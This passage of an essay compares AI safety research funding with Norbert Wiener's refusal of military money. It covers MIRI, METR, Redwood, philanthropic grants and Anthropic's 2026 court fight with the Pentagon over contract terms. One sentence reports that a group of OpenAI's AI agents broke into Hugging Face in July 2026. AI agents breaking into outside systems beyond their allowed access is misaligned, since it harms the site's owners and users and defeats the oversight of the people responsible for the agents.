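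MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its results private resembles the pledge about publication in Wiener's *Atlantic* letter more than any choice about funding. Wiener soon gave up his pledge, while MIRI kept its results private for longer. Since the research disappointed the researchers themselves, secrecy probably prevented very little harm, but it made the work harder for outsiders to judge or build on.

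Poor results and the speed of AI progress seem to explain MIRI's history better than pressure from patrons. But the case is weak evidence that relying on a few patrons is harmless. Open Philanthropy's sevenfold increase in funding depended heavily on one reviewer, and a less favourable review might have kept the group small. Nobody can count the theorists who never entered the field because it had so few other employers.

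Theoretical research now has far more money. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is about twenty times its last large grant to MIRI, although $52 million of it depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Coefficient has also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. According to Transformer, MIRI is unlikely to benefit much from Anthropic's new wealth because it opposes what the company is doing.

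### How far the comparison with cybernetics holds

Wiener founded cybernetics, but his colleagues still took the military money he avoided. AI safety has no single founder to set an example. People who refuse company money do so for themselves or their own organizations, and others accept it. In both fields, only a minority refuse, and the main funders remain in place.

METR's reasons for refusing differ from Wiener's. Wiener wanted to avoid taking part in something he thought wrong, and he could do that whether or not anyone noticed. METR wants other people to trust its judgements about AI companies. Its refusal works only if the public knows about it and believes it, so METR needs a published rule more than Wiener did.

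The two cases differ most in what the funded researchers examine. Some AI safety groups test the products of companies in which their patrons hold shares, or help write rules for those companies, whereas the Air Force did not pay the BCL to assess the Air Force's own safety. A military patron could distort cybernetics by favoring certain problems, but a patron of AI safety could also have a stake in the findings.

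Private donors have some advantages over the armed services. They do not classify results, and no legislature can stop all of them with one amendment. They can also act quickly. A typical Coefficient grant now needs only one person's approval besides the investigator's, and Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. Artificial intelligence research benefited greatly from similar freedom at the Advanced Research Projects Agency. But a laboratory that depends on one enthusiastic person at a foundation is as vulnerable as the BCL was when it depended on two Air Force officials.

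Government money would reduce that risk, but Berger told Smith that the public AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at the UK institute. Philanthropic funders can therefore weaken the main alternative to their own money by paying well, although Berger also hopes that people they train will later work for regulators.

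Wiener kept his independence but lost most of his influence over how the government spent its research money. The example of Redwood Research suggests that AI safety researchers need not choose so strictly between having influence as company employees and having independence as protesters. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main groups to analyse the incident. Berger says Redwood would not exist without philanthropy.

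OpenAI needed Redwood's expertise and a reputation that did not depend on OpenAI's payroll. Wiener had expertise too, but the armed services could ask other mathematicians. OpenAI could also choose a friendlier group next time, so an outside group will probably keep its influence only while companies find its approval useful or a government makes them seek it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Defense Department. Anthropic was a supplier turning down a customer, so its refusal differs from Wiener's letter, although the two look similar. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and it wanted to keep selling Claude to the armed services on terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and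 "mass surveillance of Americans".

The secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

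Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on separate legal powers. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude and use another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic's unrelated business for the refusal. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasizes this distinction.

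The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on the other designation, upholding the department's decision on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Two of the three judges thought the department had ample support for its view that Claude posed a national-security risk, and the third dissented. The ruling allowed the department to restrict its own use of Claude and its contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

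On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

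A research patron pays for work that might otherwise not happen, and can end it by withdrawing the money. The Pentagon was instead buying a product that Anthropic already sold to many others, while Wiener's field had nothing comparable to sell. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in the month of the refusal, so its safety researchers' jobs did not depend on a $200 million contract.

The government, however, could order other companies to stop dealing with a group, whereas a foundation such as Coefficient can refuse to fund the group but has no such power. If enough contractors had dropped Claude altogether to stay on good terms with the Pentagon, Anthropic could have lost far more than one contract, and its budget for research that the Pentagon had never paid for might have shrunk.

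Anthropic's position was also less sweeping than Wiener's. Wiener refused to help the missile researcher at all, whereas Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national-security work and objected to two uses. In that respect, Anthropic was more like Wiener's employer, MIT, which took military contracts, than like Wiener himself. The objection about replaceability applies here too, since the department could get a model from another company that accepted the department's terms.
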